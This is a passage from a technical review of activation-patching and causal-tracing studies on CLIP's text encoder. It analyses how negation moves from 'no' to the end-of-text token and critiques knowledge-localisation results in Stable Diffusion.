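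The logic-gate cases that Heimersheim and Nanda describe are two extremes. If a later block needs both positions, each single patch has an effect of 0 and the interaction is 1. If either position is enough, each patch has an effect of 1 and the interaction is −1. The encoder has transferred and processed the same information in both cases, which differ only in how a later block combines the two positions.

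Interactions of this size do occur. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes attention heads from GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Some of these heads are backups that take over when others fail. Removing eleven heads together lowers the model's margin by 1.30, almost twice the total of 0.67 from removing each one separately, whereas the effects for a random set of the same size are roughly additive. On the same task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads reduced the preference for the right name by less than replacing the outputs of only the 26 heads thought to perform the task.

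How far this applies to a swap of "some" for "no" is less clear. The same paper bounds the interaction between a patched component and everything that bypasses it:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, \max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component between the two runs, $\delta_B$ is the change in the bypass, and the last factor measures the curvature of the later computation. This interaction is also the difference between the effects measured by patching in the two directions. Small changes to a prompt should therefore keep it small, as they did in GPT-2 small. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both directions ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On two tasks with larger changes, the correlation was about 0.51. CLIP's one-word swaps resemble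 the first case, but a whole hidden state is a far bigger component than one head, so the GPT-2 result is only limited evidence that the two directions would agree in CLIP.

The interaction is zero in layer 0 and in the last layer. In layer 0, only the state at "no" differs, so $\delta_B$ is zero. In the last layer, the text vector depends only on the EOT position. Copying from "no" into "some" and copying the other way must therefore agree in these two layers, and can disagree only in the layers between them.

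The toy encoder is additive because each slot holds one variable and each block reads only what it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from programs in much this style and found no measurable interaction in 99 of them. They warn that compiled models are probably a poor guide to trained ones.

### What a layer's mean and standard deviation measure

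The published negation map has five positions from the negator onwards. Its first and last layers must therefore have effects of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), each with a mean of 0.2 and a population standard deviation of 0.4. The table compares them with invented values for middle layers. In every row, patching all five positions together would give an effect of exactly 1.

| Layer | Effects at the five positions | Mean | Standard deviation |
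|---|---|---|---|
| All the effect at "no" | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All the effect at EOT | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Even split, additive | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Spread over all five, additive | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two positions that partly need each other | 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Two positions, either sufficient | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

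When effects are additive, they sum to 1 in every layer, so their mean is 0.2 in every layer of every encoder. The mean can differ from 0.2 only when effects are not additive. A dip in the middle layers therefore means that the positions depend on one another, which is equally compatible with a lot of processing in those layers and with very little.

This undercuts *NAST*'s use of the mean to estimate how much each layer contributes to negation. If the average covers all token positions, the first and last layers must have equal means and therefore equal scaled weights. If it covers only the word "no", layer 0 must have a mean of 1 and the last layer a mean of 0. Either way, the method determines how the first and last layers' weights compare before anyone runs the model, and it would do the same for a swap of "left" and "right". Layer 0 also comes before the first block, so it has no attention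 weights for the training to adjust.

The standard deviation falls when an effect splits across positions, for example from 0.40 to 0.24. This fall reflects a less concentrated effect, not a smaller one or less processing. The standard deviation is also an unreliable measure of localisation when positions are redundant, because two positions that are each sufficient give 0.49, higher than the 0.40 for one.

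Averaging over sentences can make the effect look split between two positions even when it sits at a single position in every sentence. Suppose the effect moves from "no" to EOT at layer 4 in half the sentences and at layer 6 in the rest. At layer 5, the averaged map then shows 0.5 at each position, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

### What remains to be discovered

The 44 free cells are still informative, because no identity fixes the layer at which the effect leaves the negator. EOT could attend to "no" directly in block 12, and the column at "no" would then stay at 1 until layer 11. Quantmeyer and colleagues observed that it falls sharply at layer 4 in CLIP, which is an empirical result. A value near 1 in layers 1 to 3 is also an empirical result, but it shows that the other positions have taken up little of consequence from "no" by then. If anything, it suggests that the negation has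 not yet been applied to the rest of the sentence.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows how much a drop of this kind can establish. It compares two inputs with different names and patches the original names' states into the run with swapped names. These patches restore 0.93 of the lost margin at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, then 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and nothing at layer 24. The drop occurs because certain marker tokens pick up information from the names in layers 13 to 16. Restoring the markers before layer 13 has no effect, because they then pick up information from the wrong names again, and separate tests that block connections point to the same layers. Patching the description, state and question tokens restores at most 0.05 at any layer, so the map also helps rule out routes through those tokens.

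Where the information goes must also be measured. It could pass from "no" through the noun, through the full stop or straight to EOT, and each route would leave a different pattern in the middle of the map. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tracks more coarsely how information leaves its starting positions, using one patch for all the positions where two prompts differ and another for all the rest. Non-additive effects show where later blocks combine several positions or draw on duplicate information.

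The identities do not apply to narrower patches. Gao and Gao's proof covers keys and values copied in every layer. When they copied them only in layers 21 to 29 of the model SmolLM3, they recovered 2.94 of the 5.55 nats, a figure that no proof by induction could have given. The early site that Meng and colleagues found in GPT is also less predetermined than the one in CLIP. They add noise to the whole subject, so when a name has several tokens, restoring one embedding at layer 0 need not recover the full effect, and the peak need not fall at layer 15 on the name's last token.

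All of these findings concern how a difference between two sentences propagates through the encoder. They don't show whether "no" propagates differently from other words, which would require comparing them.

### Patching part of a state, or reading every token

Most of the identities depend on copying whole hidden states. An attention or MLP layer's output is only one term in the sum that makes up a state, and the rest bypasses the patch through the residual stream. Copying the last block's attention or MLP output at EOT therefore doesn't guarantee a CTE of 1, because the contributions of the eleven earlier blocks still come from the "some" run. Copying one layer's outputs at every position doesn't guarantee it either. The map has no layer 0, since that layer comes before the first attention and MLP outputs.

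Effects at positions before the changed word are still zero, because the outputs there are the same in both runs. Copying all 24 attention and MLP outputs at EOT together still gives an effect of exactly 1, because the embedding they are added to is the same in both sentences.

Patching individual attention or MLP outputs can reveal effects that are hidden when whole states are patched. In the toy encoder, copying the MLP output of block 8 at EOT has an effect of 1, while copying the attention output of the same block has an effect of 0 because it only retrieves the noun. Copying the attention output of block 4 at EOT also has an effect of 1. The two nonzero effects sum to 2 because the patches intervene on successive steps of one chain. In trained models, Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single attention or MLP output generally had a negligible effect, and they had to restore ten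 layers at a time.

Other identities fail when a later model uses more than the EOT state. Image generators that use CLIP's text encoder typically take the final states at all positions, so copying the last-layer state at EOT may not reproduce the full change, and copying the states at "no" or the noun can have an effect of its own. The tokens that pad a prompt to a fixed length also matter, because CLIP's encoder has no mask for padding and the padding states take up content from the text before them (*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). Three identities remain: no effect before the changed word, the full effect at that word in layer 0, and the full effect when a patch covers every position in a layer, including padding.

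## Experiments that swap states between captions and foils

Two studies have swapped states between sentences with and without "no" throughout CLIP's text encoder. Quantmeyer and colleagues used the everyday photographs in VALSE, and *NAST* used chest X-rays. Their maps give values for the 44 cells that the procedure leaves open, so they can show when the difference made by "no" leaves its original position and where it goes.

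### Which VALSE items the map covers

Quantmeyer and colleagues drew their map only from the clearly correct items, in the first column below.

| | Clearly correct ($d > 1$) | Ambiguous | Clearly incorrect ($d \leq -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the caption | 72 | 150 | 28 |
| Negation in the foil | 81 | 145 | 14 |

CLIP answered about 336 of the 490 usable items correctly (68.6%). It therefore got roughly 183 of the 295 ambiguous items right too, but by narrow margins.

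The 153 traced items are unlikely to be typical. Among items whose picture shows the object in question, $d$ correlates with the object's share of the picture (r = 0.32). Keeping only objects that fill at least a tenth of the picture removes 43% of these items and raises accuracy to 85%. The map for negated foils therefore probably over-represents large, prominent objects. Sentence length matters less. Longer sentences produce more similar text vectors for caption and foil, which is associated with a slightly lower $d$, but excluding long sentences hardly changes accuracy.

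Quantmeyer and colleagues themselves doubt that causal tracing suits a skill as unreliable as CLIP's handling of negation. Earlier studies used it on tasks that language models do reliably, such as recalling simple facts. Here it can show how "no" affects the score when CLIP gets an item right, but not why CLIP gets so many others wrong.

### The route from "no" to EOT

The table gives the published averages. In each cell, the first figure is for negation in the foil and the second is for negation in the caption. The last column, which is not in the published data, sums the five positions.

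| Layer | "no" | First noun token | Further noun tokens | Full stop | EOT | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.09 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 1.03 / 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.01 / −0.02 | 0.98 / 1.03 |
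| 4 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.19 / 0.13 | 1.01 / 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.55 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.84 / 1.44 |
| 6 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.40 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.86 / 1.37 |
| 7 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.38 | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.81 / 1.34 |
| 8 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.77 / 1.29 |
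| 9 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 1.23 |
| 11 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 1.18 |
| 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

When the foil contains the negation, most of the effect is at "no" through layer 3. At layer 4, the effect at "no" falls from 0.69 to 0.18, and the full stop and EOT now have the largest effects. Their effects are similar in layers 5 to 7, but EOT's is larger in later layers. Quantmeyer and colleagues interpret this as a path through the encoder, from the negator to the last two positions and then to EOT alone.

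Patching the state at "no" after layer 3 instead of at layer 0 loses 0.31 of the effect. A patch after layer 4 comes too late for block 4 to use, and it loses another 0.51, so this part of the effect depends on block 4. The blocks after the fourth account for the remaining 0.18. Block 4 also contains the attention head that responds most selectively to "no", so two kinds of measurement point to the same block.

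For negated captions, the transfer starts earlier. Patching "no" after layer 3 reproduces only 0.48 of the effect, and the first noun token already has an effect of 0.44. Describing layers 0 to 3 as a stage confined to the negator therefore fits only the other half of the data.

### Do the middle positions need each other?

Quantmeyer and colleagues note that no single position in the middle layers restores more than 60% of the effect. They conclude that the encoder distributes the negation over several positions and has to combine them. The 60% is a single value, measured at the first noun token in layer 4 for negated captions. For negated foils, the highest value in layers 4 to 7 is 36%.

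The sums are a better test, because any departure from 1 reflects interactions between positions. With negation in the foil, the sums in layers 5 to 11 lie between 0.77 and 0.88, so some of the effect appears only when several positions change together. With negation in the caption, they lie between 1.18 and 1.44, because the positions largely duplicate one another. In this case the encoder depends less on combining them than the 60% ceiling suggests.

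The map averages all further noun tokens into one position, which makes the sums slightly too low for long nouns. This can't explain the excess for negated captions. It is also unlikely to explain the shortfall for negated foils, because closing the gap at layer 8 would take an average of nearly seven further tokens per noun.

Patching several positions at once would settle this question, but Quantmeyer and colleagues note that their study did not do so. For example, copying the layer 6 states of both the full stop and EOT would show whether together they reproduce more than 0.58, the sum of their separate effects for negated foils.

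### The noun in negated captions

The two halves differ most at the first noun token, where the effect reaches 0.60 when the caption contains "no" and 0.17 when the foil does. Quantmeyer and colleagues speculate that CLIP can confirm an object's presence as soon as it detects the object, but has to search the whole picture to confirm its absence, and that this search requires more information about the object in the text vector.

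The explanation has a problem, since the text encoder has no access to the picture. But the picture does affect the measurement. Written with text vectors scaled to length 1, the effect is

$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p)=\frac{f(I)\cdot(\hat g^{*}-\hat g_{\text{some}})}{f(I)\cdot(\hat g_{\text{no}}-\hat g_{\text{some}})}$$

where $\hat g^{*}$ is the text vector after the patch. The image vector $f(I)$ determines which part of the text vector's movement counts.

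In a made-up example, replacing "some people" with "no people" lowers the text vector's "people" component by 2 and raises its "empty scene" component by 1. Copying only the noun's state lowers the "people" component by 0.2 and raises the "empty scene" component by 0.6. The noun's effect is then 0.2/2 = 0.1 for a picture that responds only to "people" and 0.6/1 = 0.6 for one that responds only to "empty scene", even though the encoder's computation is the same in both cases.

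The two halves of VALSE also contain different sentences. "There are no people." recurs often enough among the negated captions to distort one of the correlations Quantmeyer and colleagues calculated. Scoring the same patched sentences against both kinds of picture would separate the effect of the image from the effect of the wording. This would require only new dot products, without running the text encoder again.

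The noun's early effect may also come partly from its position right after "no". *TIE* (2026), a study of text-to-image generation, measured how strongly attributes and objects attend to each other in the first block of two larger CLIP text encoders. In one encoder, attention separated correct pairs from incorrect ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.980 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The AUC fell to 0.648 after the study removed the influence of distance between the words, so much of the apparent grammatical link was due to proximity. VALSE cannot separate the effects of grammar and proximity either, because its negator always comes directly before the noun phrase.

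### Tracing negation in chest X-rays

*NAST* repeated the experiment with 5,013 pairs that contrast "severe" with "no" across 13 findings. Its labels come from annotated radiology reports, and the base model is CLIP ViT-B/32 before any medical training.

The sample is much larger than VALSE's, but its text varies little. Thirteen findings give 13 sentence pairs, so the text encoder processes only 26 different sentences. Each patch produces at most one new text vector per pair and direction, however many X-rays there are, so thousands of values of $f(I)$ in the formula above share 13 sets of text vectors. The number 5,013 therefore overstates how widely the study tested the text encoder.

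CLIP's weakness on X-rays is a more serious problem. *NAST* selected pairs by the certainty of the diagnosis and apparently not by $d$, so the labels are clear, but CLIP may not be able to tell the two sentences apart. In a separate test on X-rays with expert labels, untuned CLIP chose between "There is [condition]" and "There is no [condition]" with only 58.3% accuracy. At the same error rate, about 2,100 of the 5,013 pairs would have a negative $d$. This estimate is rough because the test used other X-rays and omitted "severe". On questions that typically offered five to seven descriptions, accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 14% to 20% for guessing.

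The X-ray map therefore probably includes errors and near ties as well as correct answers, whereas VALSE's map excludes those errors and near ties. Quantmeyer and colleagues raised a doubt about tracing an unreliable skill, and it applies more strongly to the X-ray map than to their own data.

*NAST* reports that the effect is concentrated in layers 0 to 3, falls sharply at layer 4, then gradually recovers as it builds up at EOT. The paper concludes that the early layers are "performing the bulk of negation-relevant computation" and that later layers gather the result.

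### Do the early layers do most of the work?

The VALSE map suggests the opposite. The state at "no" holds nothing about the noun, so the encoder can combine the two only at later positions. For negated foils, the states that could hold both have small effects at layer 3, with 0.15 at the first noun token, 0.07 at the full stop and 0.01 at EOT. The simplest reading is that the encoder has mostly not yet combined "no" with its noun, although a state with a small effect might already combine them if later blocks use it only together with other states. For negated captions, the effect at the noun is 0.44, so the encoder may have combined them by this layer, but copying a state cannot show whether the noun's position holds a negated noun or only some information about "no".

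*NAST* also relies on a bar chart of average effects per layer, where the average falls at layer 4 as well. The corresponding average in VALSE does not fall at that layer. The sum over positions rises from 0.98 to 1.01 for negated foils and from 1.03 to 1.31 for negated captions.

The direction of copying could explain the discrepancy. For patients without the disease, the formula printed in *NAST* copies states from "severe" into "no", the reverse of the procedure for VALSE. Let $F$ be the sum of single effects in the usual direction and $I$ the total interaction, so that $F + I = 1$. In the reverse direction, each patch removes a position's own effect along with its interactions with all the others. If interactions involve only pairs of positions, adding up these losses counts every interaction twice, and the reverse sum $R$ is

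$$R = F + 2I = 2 - F$$

For VALSE's negated captions, $F$ is 1.31 at layer 4 and 1.44 at layer 5, so $R$ would be 0.69 and 0.56. The table shows the average of VALSE's two halves when only the negated captions change direction.

| Sum over positions, average of both halves | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves copied from "no" into "some" | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
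| Negated captions copied the other way | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The second row, unlike the first, has the shape that *NAST* describes, with high values in the early layers, a drop from layer 4 and a gradual recovery. This is only indirect evidence, because the X-ray sentences may interact differently inside the encoder and small values of $d$ may have distorted the averages. But it shows that the middle layers can look unimportant merely because half of the patches run in the opposite direction.

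### What the X-ray map replicates

Much of the agreement between the two maps was certain in advance.

| Feature | VALSE | Chest X-rays | Fixed by the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect before "no" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full effect at "no" in layer 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full effect at EOT in the last layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharp fall at layer 4 | At "no" | In the overall pattern and the layer average | No |
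| Full stop and EOT share the middle layers | For negated foils | Not reported | No |
| Larger role for the noun in negated captions | Yes | Not reported separately | No |

The fall at layer 4 is the only substantive finding common to both studies. It appears with both photographs and X-rays, with both everyday nouns and disease names, and with both "some" and "severe", so it is unlikely to be specific to VALSE's pictures.

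The replication is still narrow. The encoder that Quantmeyer and colleagues traced has 12 layers of eight heads, like ViT-B/32's text encoder, and may be the same network. If so, for every sentence that begins "There is no", the state at "no" is identical in the two studies at every layer. Only the rest of the sentence and the run that receives the state differ. A stronger test would use a differently trained text encoder or put the negator elsewhere in the sentence, as in "The street has no cars."

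### Patches at the pooled output and in image encoders

In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) also patched CLIP ViT-B/32, using statements that contradict the picture, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear". Patching single attention heads had little effect. Patching the pooled output or the final projection raised the cosine similarity to the correct text by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. That is 5 to 7 points on the scale used for $d$, well above the threshold of 1 for a clearly correct VALSE item.

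The interpretation of this depends on which encoder was patched, and Thube's description is contradictory. Thube writes that the patches move image embeddings towards the correct text, but also that the two runs in each trial use the same image with different statements. CLIP's image encoder would then produce identical states in both runs, so copying one into the other would change nothing. If the text encoder was patched instead, replacing its pooled output would substitute the other sentence's vector and so produce the full effect by construction, as happens at EOT in layer 12.

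In Thube's control, states from randomly chosen runs had smaller effects than states from the matching run. This shows that the content of the copied state matters, but replacing one whole text vector with another would produce the same difference. The result therefore doesn't show that CLIP computes spatial relations late in the network.

Other work has patched the image side of vision-language models. Quantmeyer's 2024 thesis, *How does CLIP process negation?*, on which the VALSE study is based, reports that MLPs in CLIP's image encoder seem more relevant to the task than attention, particularly in early layers. For image patches, Kumar S and colleagues compared each state's causal effect with how much its patch overlapped the object named in the text. The correlation over 100 samples was only 0.062, and the state that recovered 0.718 of the lost similarity came from a patch that barely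 overlapped the object. A strong effect at a position is therefore weak evidence about what that position originally contained, which is also a reason for caution in interpreting the full stop's effect in VALSE.

Weak effects from single heads also don't firmly establish that an encoder lacks the information being tested. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) patched heads one by one in generative vision-language models that answered questions about directions such as left and right. Heads in the vision encoder showed only a weak and diffuse signal, but patching whole layers showed that the encoder passes directional information to the language model. The study also made each answer the clean one equally often, so that a head that merely favours one answer would not stand out.

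### Colours, spatial relations and word order

A map for "no" is hard to judge without maps for other words, and Quantmeyer and colleagues likewise write that the degree of localisation is hard to interpret without results from other tasks. The closest comparison for CLIP's text encoder is *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026), which changed one concept in a caption but did not swap states. Garg and Shani trained a linear probe on the original captions to identify a colour or a spatial relation, then tested whether it identified the new word in the edited captions. They scored the probe by its accuracy minus chance and used a probe that receives only word counts as the baseline.

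| ViT-B/32, layer 12 | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| State at EOT | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| States at the changed word | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| Cosine between original and edited EOT states | 0.943 | 0.992 |

The encoder keeps the identity of a relation such as "on" or "beneath" at the word's own position but passes little of it to EOT in a form the probe can use. Colour does reach EOT, but the probe can barely read it there before layer 11. Part of the loss comes from compressing up to five sentences into one vector. With a single sentence, EOT keeps 52% of the word-count baseline for relations and 98% for colours.

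These results show that CTE does not measure how far an edit moves the EOT state. A map for "on" against "beneath" would start and end with the same full effects as the map for "no", even though the edit hardly moves the EOT state. A comparison of words would therefore need to report the raw change in score next to each map. It might well show that information about relations takes a similar path to information about negation, but that less of it reaches the EOT state.

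Matching sentence lengths would also matter. At the embedding layer, the EOT state contains only the EOT embedding and a position vector, yet the EOT states of captions with different relations already have a cosine similarity of 0.996 rather than 1. The difference must come from relations of unequal length, which shift EOT to another position.

Testing word order would require a different design. Garg and Shani swapped subject and object, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and a probe on the EOT state distinguished the two versions with 57.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Even that may partly reflect which arrangement is more plausible. Because the swap changes two positions, copying a single embedding turns "cat on mat" into "mat on mat" or "cat on cat", and only copying both nouns guarantees an effect of 1 at layer 0. The interactions that complicate the case of "no" would therefore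 be present from the first layer.

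## Experiments that corrupt prompts in image generators

Several image generators also take their text input from CLIP's text encoder. Tracing experiments on one of them, Stable Diffusion, located visual concepts at a single site in the encoder's first block. These experiments measured something quite different from the early effect at "no", although the results sound similar.

### How Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder

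Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a UNet network estimates the noise to subtract, and the caption influences this estimate through cross-attention. Each image patch forms a query, each text token supplies a key and a value, and the patch receives a weighted mixture of the values. The text encoder's output stays the same at every step. Versions 1.x use the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 12 blocks and represents each token as a state of 768 numbers. Versions 2.x use a larger encoder, ViT-H, from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

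The UNet uses the text encoder's states at all positions, not only at EOT as in image–text matching. In "A photo of an apple in a room", the state at "apple" can therefore affect the picture without passing through EOT.

In practice, the EOT state still has the most influence on the image. *Padding Tone* (2025) kept the EOT state and replaced all the others with states from a prompt containing only padding. It rated the images by CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a caption. The images scored 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.30 in the later Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the full prompt. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to judge whether images from SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, matched their prompts. With the EOT state alone, 62% matched, compared with 73% with all states.

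### Noise on the subject, one component restored

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the noise method that Meng and colleagues had developed for GPT. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

1. Generate an image from a caption, such as "A photo of an apple in a room", and store the text encoder's activations.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embedding of the subject, here "apple", so that the image no longer fits the caption.
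3. Keep the noise, but copy one attention or MLP output at one token from the clean run. The encoder has 24 such layers, two per block.
4. Generate an image from the result and compare it with the original caption.

The subject is whatever expresses the attribute under study. In "airplane in the style of van gogh", the noise goes on "van gogh".

| Attribute | Example | Combinations | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
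| Objects | "photo of a vase in a room" | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | "town in the style of monet" | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
| Colour | "a blue car" | 80 objects, 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | "A giraffe eating" | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |

Basu and colleagues also wrote 96 captions for viewpoint and 96 for count, but left both out of the main analysis because Stable Diffusion often got them wrong even when no noise was added. Quantmeyer and colleagues likewise mapped only the items that CLIP clearly got right.

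The effect of restoring component $a$ is defined as

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \left|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_a, c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{noisy}}, c)\,\right|$$

where $c$ is the caption, $x_a$ the image after the restoration and $x_{\text{noisy}}$ the image without it. AIE stands for average indirect effect. Since the second score is the same for every component of a given caption, Basu and colleagues dropped it and used the first score alone.

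To set a CLIPScore threshold, Basu and colleagues had people judge whether each restored image was faithful to its caption, using 10 prompts per attribute. They kept the components that worked for all 10 prompts, averaged the CLIPScore of each, and used the lowest of these averages as the threshold for the full set of captions.

In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token passed, and it passed for all four attributes. Basu and colleagues call this layer "self-attn-0", but in the numbering used here it belongs to block 1, and its output first enters the state at layer 1. In the UNet, the method picked out many components, which differed by attribute. For example, the UNet's first self-attention layer passed for style but not for objects, colour or action.

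An appendix extends the result to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its ViT-H encoder, which has 46 attention and MLP layers. In the example images, restoring the first attention output brings the subject back, while restoring the attention output in the fourth or tenth block does not. The appendix gives no scores, so it is unclear whether other components recover part of the effect.

### Why the first attention layer has an advantage

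The design favours early components. With noise $\varepsilon$ on the embedding $e_s$ of the subject's token, the state at that token after the last block is

$$h_s^{(12)} = e_s + \varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{12}\left(a_s^{(k)} + m_s^{(k)}\right)$$

Restoring one attention output replaces a single $a_s^{(k)}$. The noise stays in the sum, and so does everything that earlier layers computed from it. Only layers after the patch can use the clean output, so the encoder recomputes 23 later contributions at this token if the patch is in block 1, but only one if it is in block 12. A late attention layer therefore tends to fail the test even if its output is important, because the patch adds only what that layer contributed. In GPT, Meng and colleagues had to restore ten layers at a time.

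The generator's reliance on EOT also limits the effect of restorations in late layers. A restoration at "apple" can reach EOT only through attention in later blocks, of which 11 remain after block 1 and none after block 12. On VALSE, most of the effect of "no" has left its original position by layer 4. If EOT picks up nouns about as early, restoring the noun in the middle blocks happens after EOT has taken in the noise. Nobody seems to have checked this for Stable Diffusion. Copying whole clean states would be a good test. If copying them at layers 2 and 3 also brought the apple back, the single site would be an artefact of restoring one component at a time.

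The causal mask helps explain why the site is at the last subject token. In "van gogh", the position of "van" cannot contain anything about "gogh". Kaplan and colleagues saw the same tendency in the encoder's final states. They generated images from one token's state at a time, with padding states everywhere else, and checked whether the token's object or phrase appeared. In SDXL-Turbo, no single token was enough for 55% of these items. For the rest, the token that was enough was usually the last. The word positions probably hold more than the 55% suggests, since the procedure also removes the EOT state that this generator normally relies on.

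The finding is a real one, because nothing in the procedure guarantees that the first attention output will restore the image. Plausibly, attention at the subject's last token also reads that token itself, so its clean output contains a second copy of the word's identity, strong enough to outweigh the noise. That would explain the result by how the word enters the encoder. Basu and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that block 1 stores what a Van Gogh painting looks like, but it doesn't show this. They also changed this layer's weights to remove concepts, which is a separate kind of evidence.

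### What the threshold and CLIPScore leave out

A threshold turns graded effects into yes-or-no results. Suppose the clean image scores 0.30, the noisy one scores 0.20, and the threshold is 0.28. A component counts as causal if restoring it raises the score to 0.29, but not if restoring it raises the score to 0.27, even though that recovers 70% of the loss. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which traces facts in language models, avoids this by reporting the recovered fraction for each state.

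The way the threshold was set makes it more likely that only one component would qualify. A component that worked for only nine of the ten prompts was excluded. If just one text-encoder component passed that step, and the UNet's components were not part of the calculation, the threshold was that component's own average score, and any other component had to score at least as high to qualify.

CLIPScore compares the image with the whole caption, so a picture of a room without the requested apple still gets credit for the room. It also uses CLIP to evaluate a system built on CLIP, so it may miss errors that come from the encoder. This is probably a minor problem for common objects and famous styles, because CLIP recognises them well and people checked some of the images. But it would make CLIPScore unusable for negation, because CLIP's affirmation bias means an image full of giraffes could score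 well against "There are no giraffes".

Kaplan and colleagues used a different judge, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, which answered yes-or-no questions. Three people checked 100 of the cases, and the model's answers matched theirs in 92.7% of cases about a single item and 81.0% of cases about one item's influence on another.

### Two early sites that don't confirm each other

| | Quantmeyer and colleagues | Basu and colleagues |
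|---|---|---|
| Difference between the runs | "no" in place of "some" | Noise on the subject's embedding |
| What the patch copies | A whole hidden state | One attention or MLP output |
| Direction | From the "no" run into the "some" run | From the clean run into the noisy run |
| What reads the encoder | A similarity score, from EOT only | The UNet, from all positions |
| Measure | Share of $d$ for a fixed photograph | CLIPScore of a generated image, with a threshold |
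| Early site | "no", layers 0 to 3 (negation in the foil) | Attention output of block 1, last subject token |

The full effect at "no" in layer 0 was certain in advance, and the high values in the next three layers show that other positions have taken up little information from "no" by then. The Stable Diffusion result concerns a single added vector, and shows that this vector can bring back a content word despite the noise. The two results are therefore not independent demonstrations that CLIP handles concepts in its early layers.

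Either finding could be true without the other. If EOT did not attend to the subject until block 10, copying the subject's whole state would work at every layer up to the ninth, a broad band rather than an early site. The attention output of block 1 might still be the only single component that restores the picture. Connecting the two findings would require a common design, such as copying single attention outputs on VALSE.

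### What happened in newer generators

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found the single site again in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in two newer open generators, SDXL and DeepFloyd. The site appeared only in models whose text representations came from a single CLIP encoder.

DeepFloyd uses T5, whose encoder lets each token attend in both directions, so information about the subject can spread beyond its last token. That explanation doesn't work for SDXL, because both of its text encoders are CLIP models with a causal mask, and one is a ViT-L, as in Stable Diffusion 1. Adding a second encoder doesn't change how the first one processes a caption, but it does change how much restoring one component can affect the image, since the other encoder still passes on the noise. The single site therefore seems to be a property of the encoder and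 generator together, and a weak basis for claims about CLIP's text encoder alone.

The 2024 paper then used a different method, which involves giving a few of the generator's cross-attention layers another prompt and checking whether the attribute changes. The older result still appears in summaries. For example, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) repeats that visual concepts "can be localized within the conditioning text-encoder".

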